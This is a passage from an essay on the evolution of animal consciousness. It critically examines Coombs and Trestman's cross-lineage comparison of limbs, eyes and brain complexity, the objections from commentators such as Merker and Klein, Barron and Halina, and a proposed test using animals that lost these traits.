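If the ratings were unrelated and all five levels were equally common, all three ratings would match in about three classes and all three would differ in about 31. The observed agreement is far stronger, but shared ancestry could account for much of it. Euarthropod classes inherited their jointed legs, so they are not independent examples of legs evolving alongside complex eyes. Coombs and Trestman count classes without correcting for this, which is the same mistake as in the 20-species example.

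The ratings for vision and the brain also overlap. An animal received the highest rating for vision if it had suitable eyes and layered visual regions, but those regions are also a sign of a complex brain on the same scale. Coombs and Trestman count the vertebrate retina, at the back of the eye, as one of these brain regions. Their definitions therefore account for part of the agreement between the two ratings.

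Lineages are better units to count than classes, and Coombs and Trestman describe the link between pivotal traits and complex brains as replicated three times. But they leave open whether complex brains evolved separately in each lineage or came from one early ancestor whose other descendants lost them. In the second case, there would be only one origin. The timing also doesn't fit the quick and reliable succession that Birch had in mind. Euarthropods probably had jointed legs more than 500 million years ago, whereas vertebrates completed the change from fins to limbs about 360 million years ago.

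#### What the commentators disputed

Merker, who proposed the midbrain theory, objected that researchers have too little evidence to conclude that all three lineages have unlimited associative learning, and that the category is too broad. Coombs and Trestman concede that they should have mapped the different forms of learning separately. Without that, their comparison cannot show whether the abilities that Ginsburg and Jablonka group together evolved together.

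Other commentators proposed explanations for the linkage. Turner and colleagues suggested that all three lineages shared a selection pressure, since complex environments favoured complex brains in each. Radomski, Bruineberg and colleagues (2025), in *Giving body to the multitrait framework*, appealed to neural reuse, in which an existing brain circuit evolves a new function. A circuit that first helped animals control their limbs might later help their descendants plan, so the two abilities would be linked by their history.

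Klein, Barron and Halina argued that changes in brain structure came first and drove changes in behaviour. Coombs and Trestman reply that one trait can make another useful, since layered visual regions would have brought little advantage without detailed information from high-resolution eyes. They think both selection and shared gene networks probably contributed to the overall pattern, but do not claim to know how much each contributed.

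None of these explanations involves consciousness, and it was not one of the traits originally compared. In the reply, Trestman argues that the findings still support the view that all three lineages are conscious. He thinks that an animal that builds things or finds its way back to a nest has to relate objects and places to its own body, and that consciousness makes this possible. He leaves open whether consciousness evolved three times or once.

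If Trestman is right about what these behaviours require, they are evidence of consciousness wherever they occur, and the other traits add little. If he is wrong, finding them alongside sharp eyes and flexible limbs does not strengthen the case for consciousness, because each rival explanation could account for the combination without it.

Animals that have lost pivotal traits, such as limbless snakes and blind cave animals, could provide a better test. Researchers could compare them with close relatives that still have the traits on trace conditioning, reversal learning and the ability to link the remaining senses, using tests based on smell or touch. If these three abilities survived the loss of limbs or sight, lineages would not need the pivotal traits to keep them. If some lineages had lost one of the abilities, researchers could check whether the other two had repeatedly disappeared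 with it.
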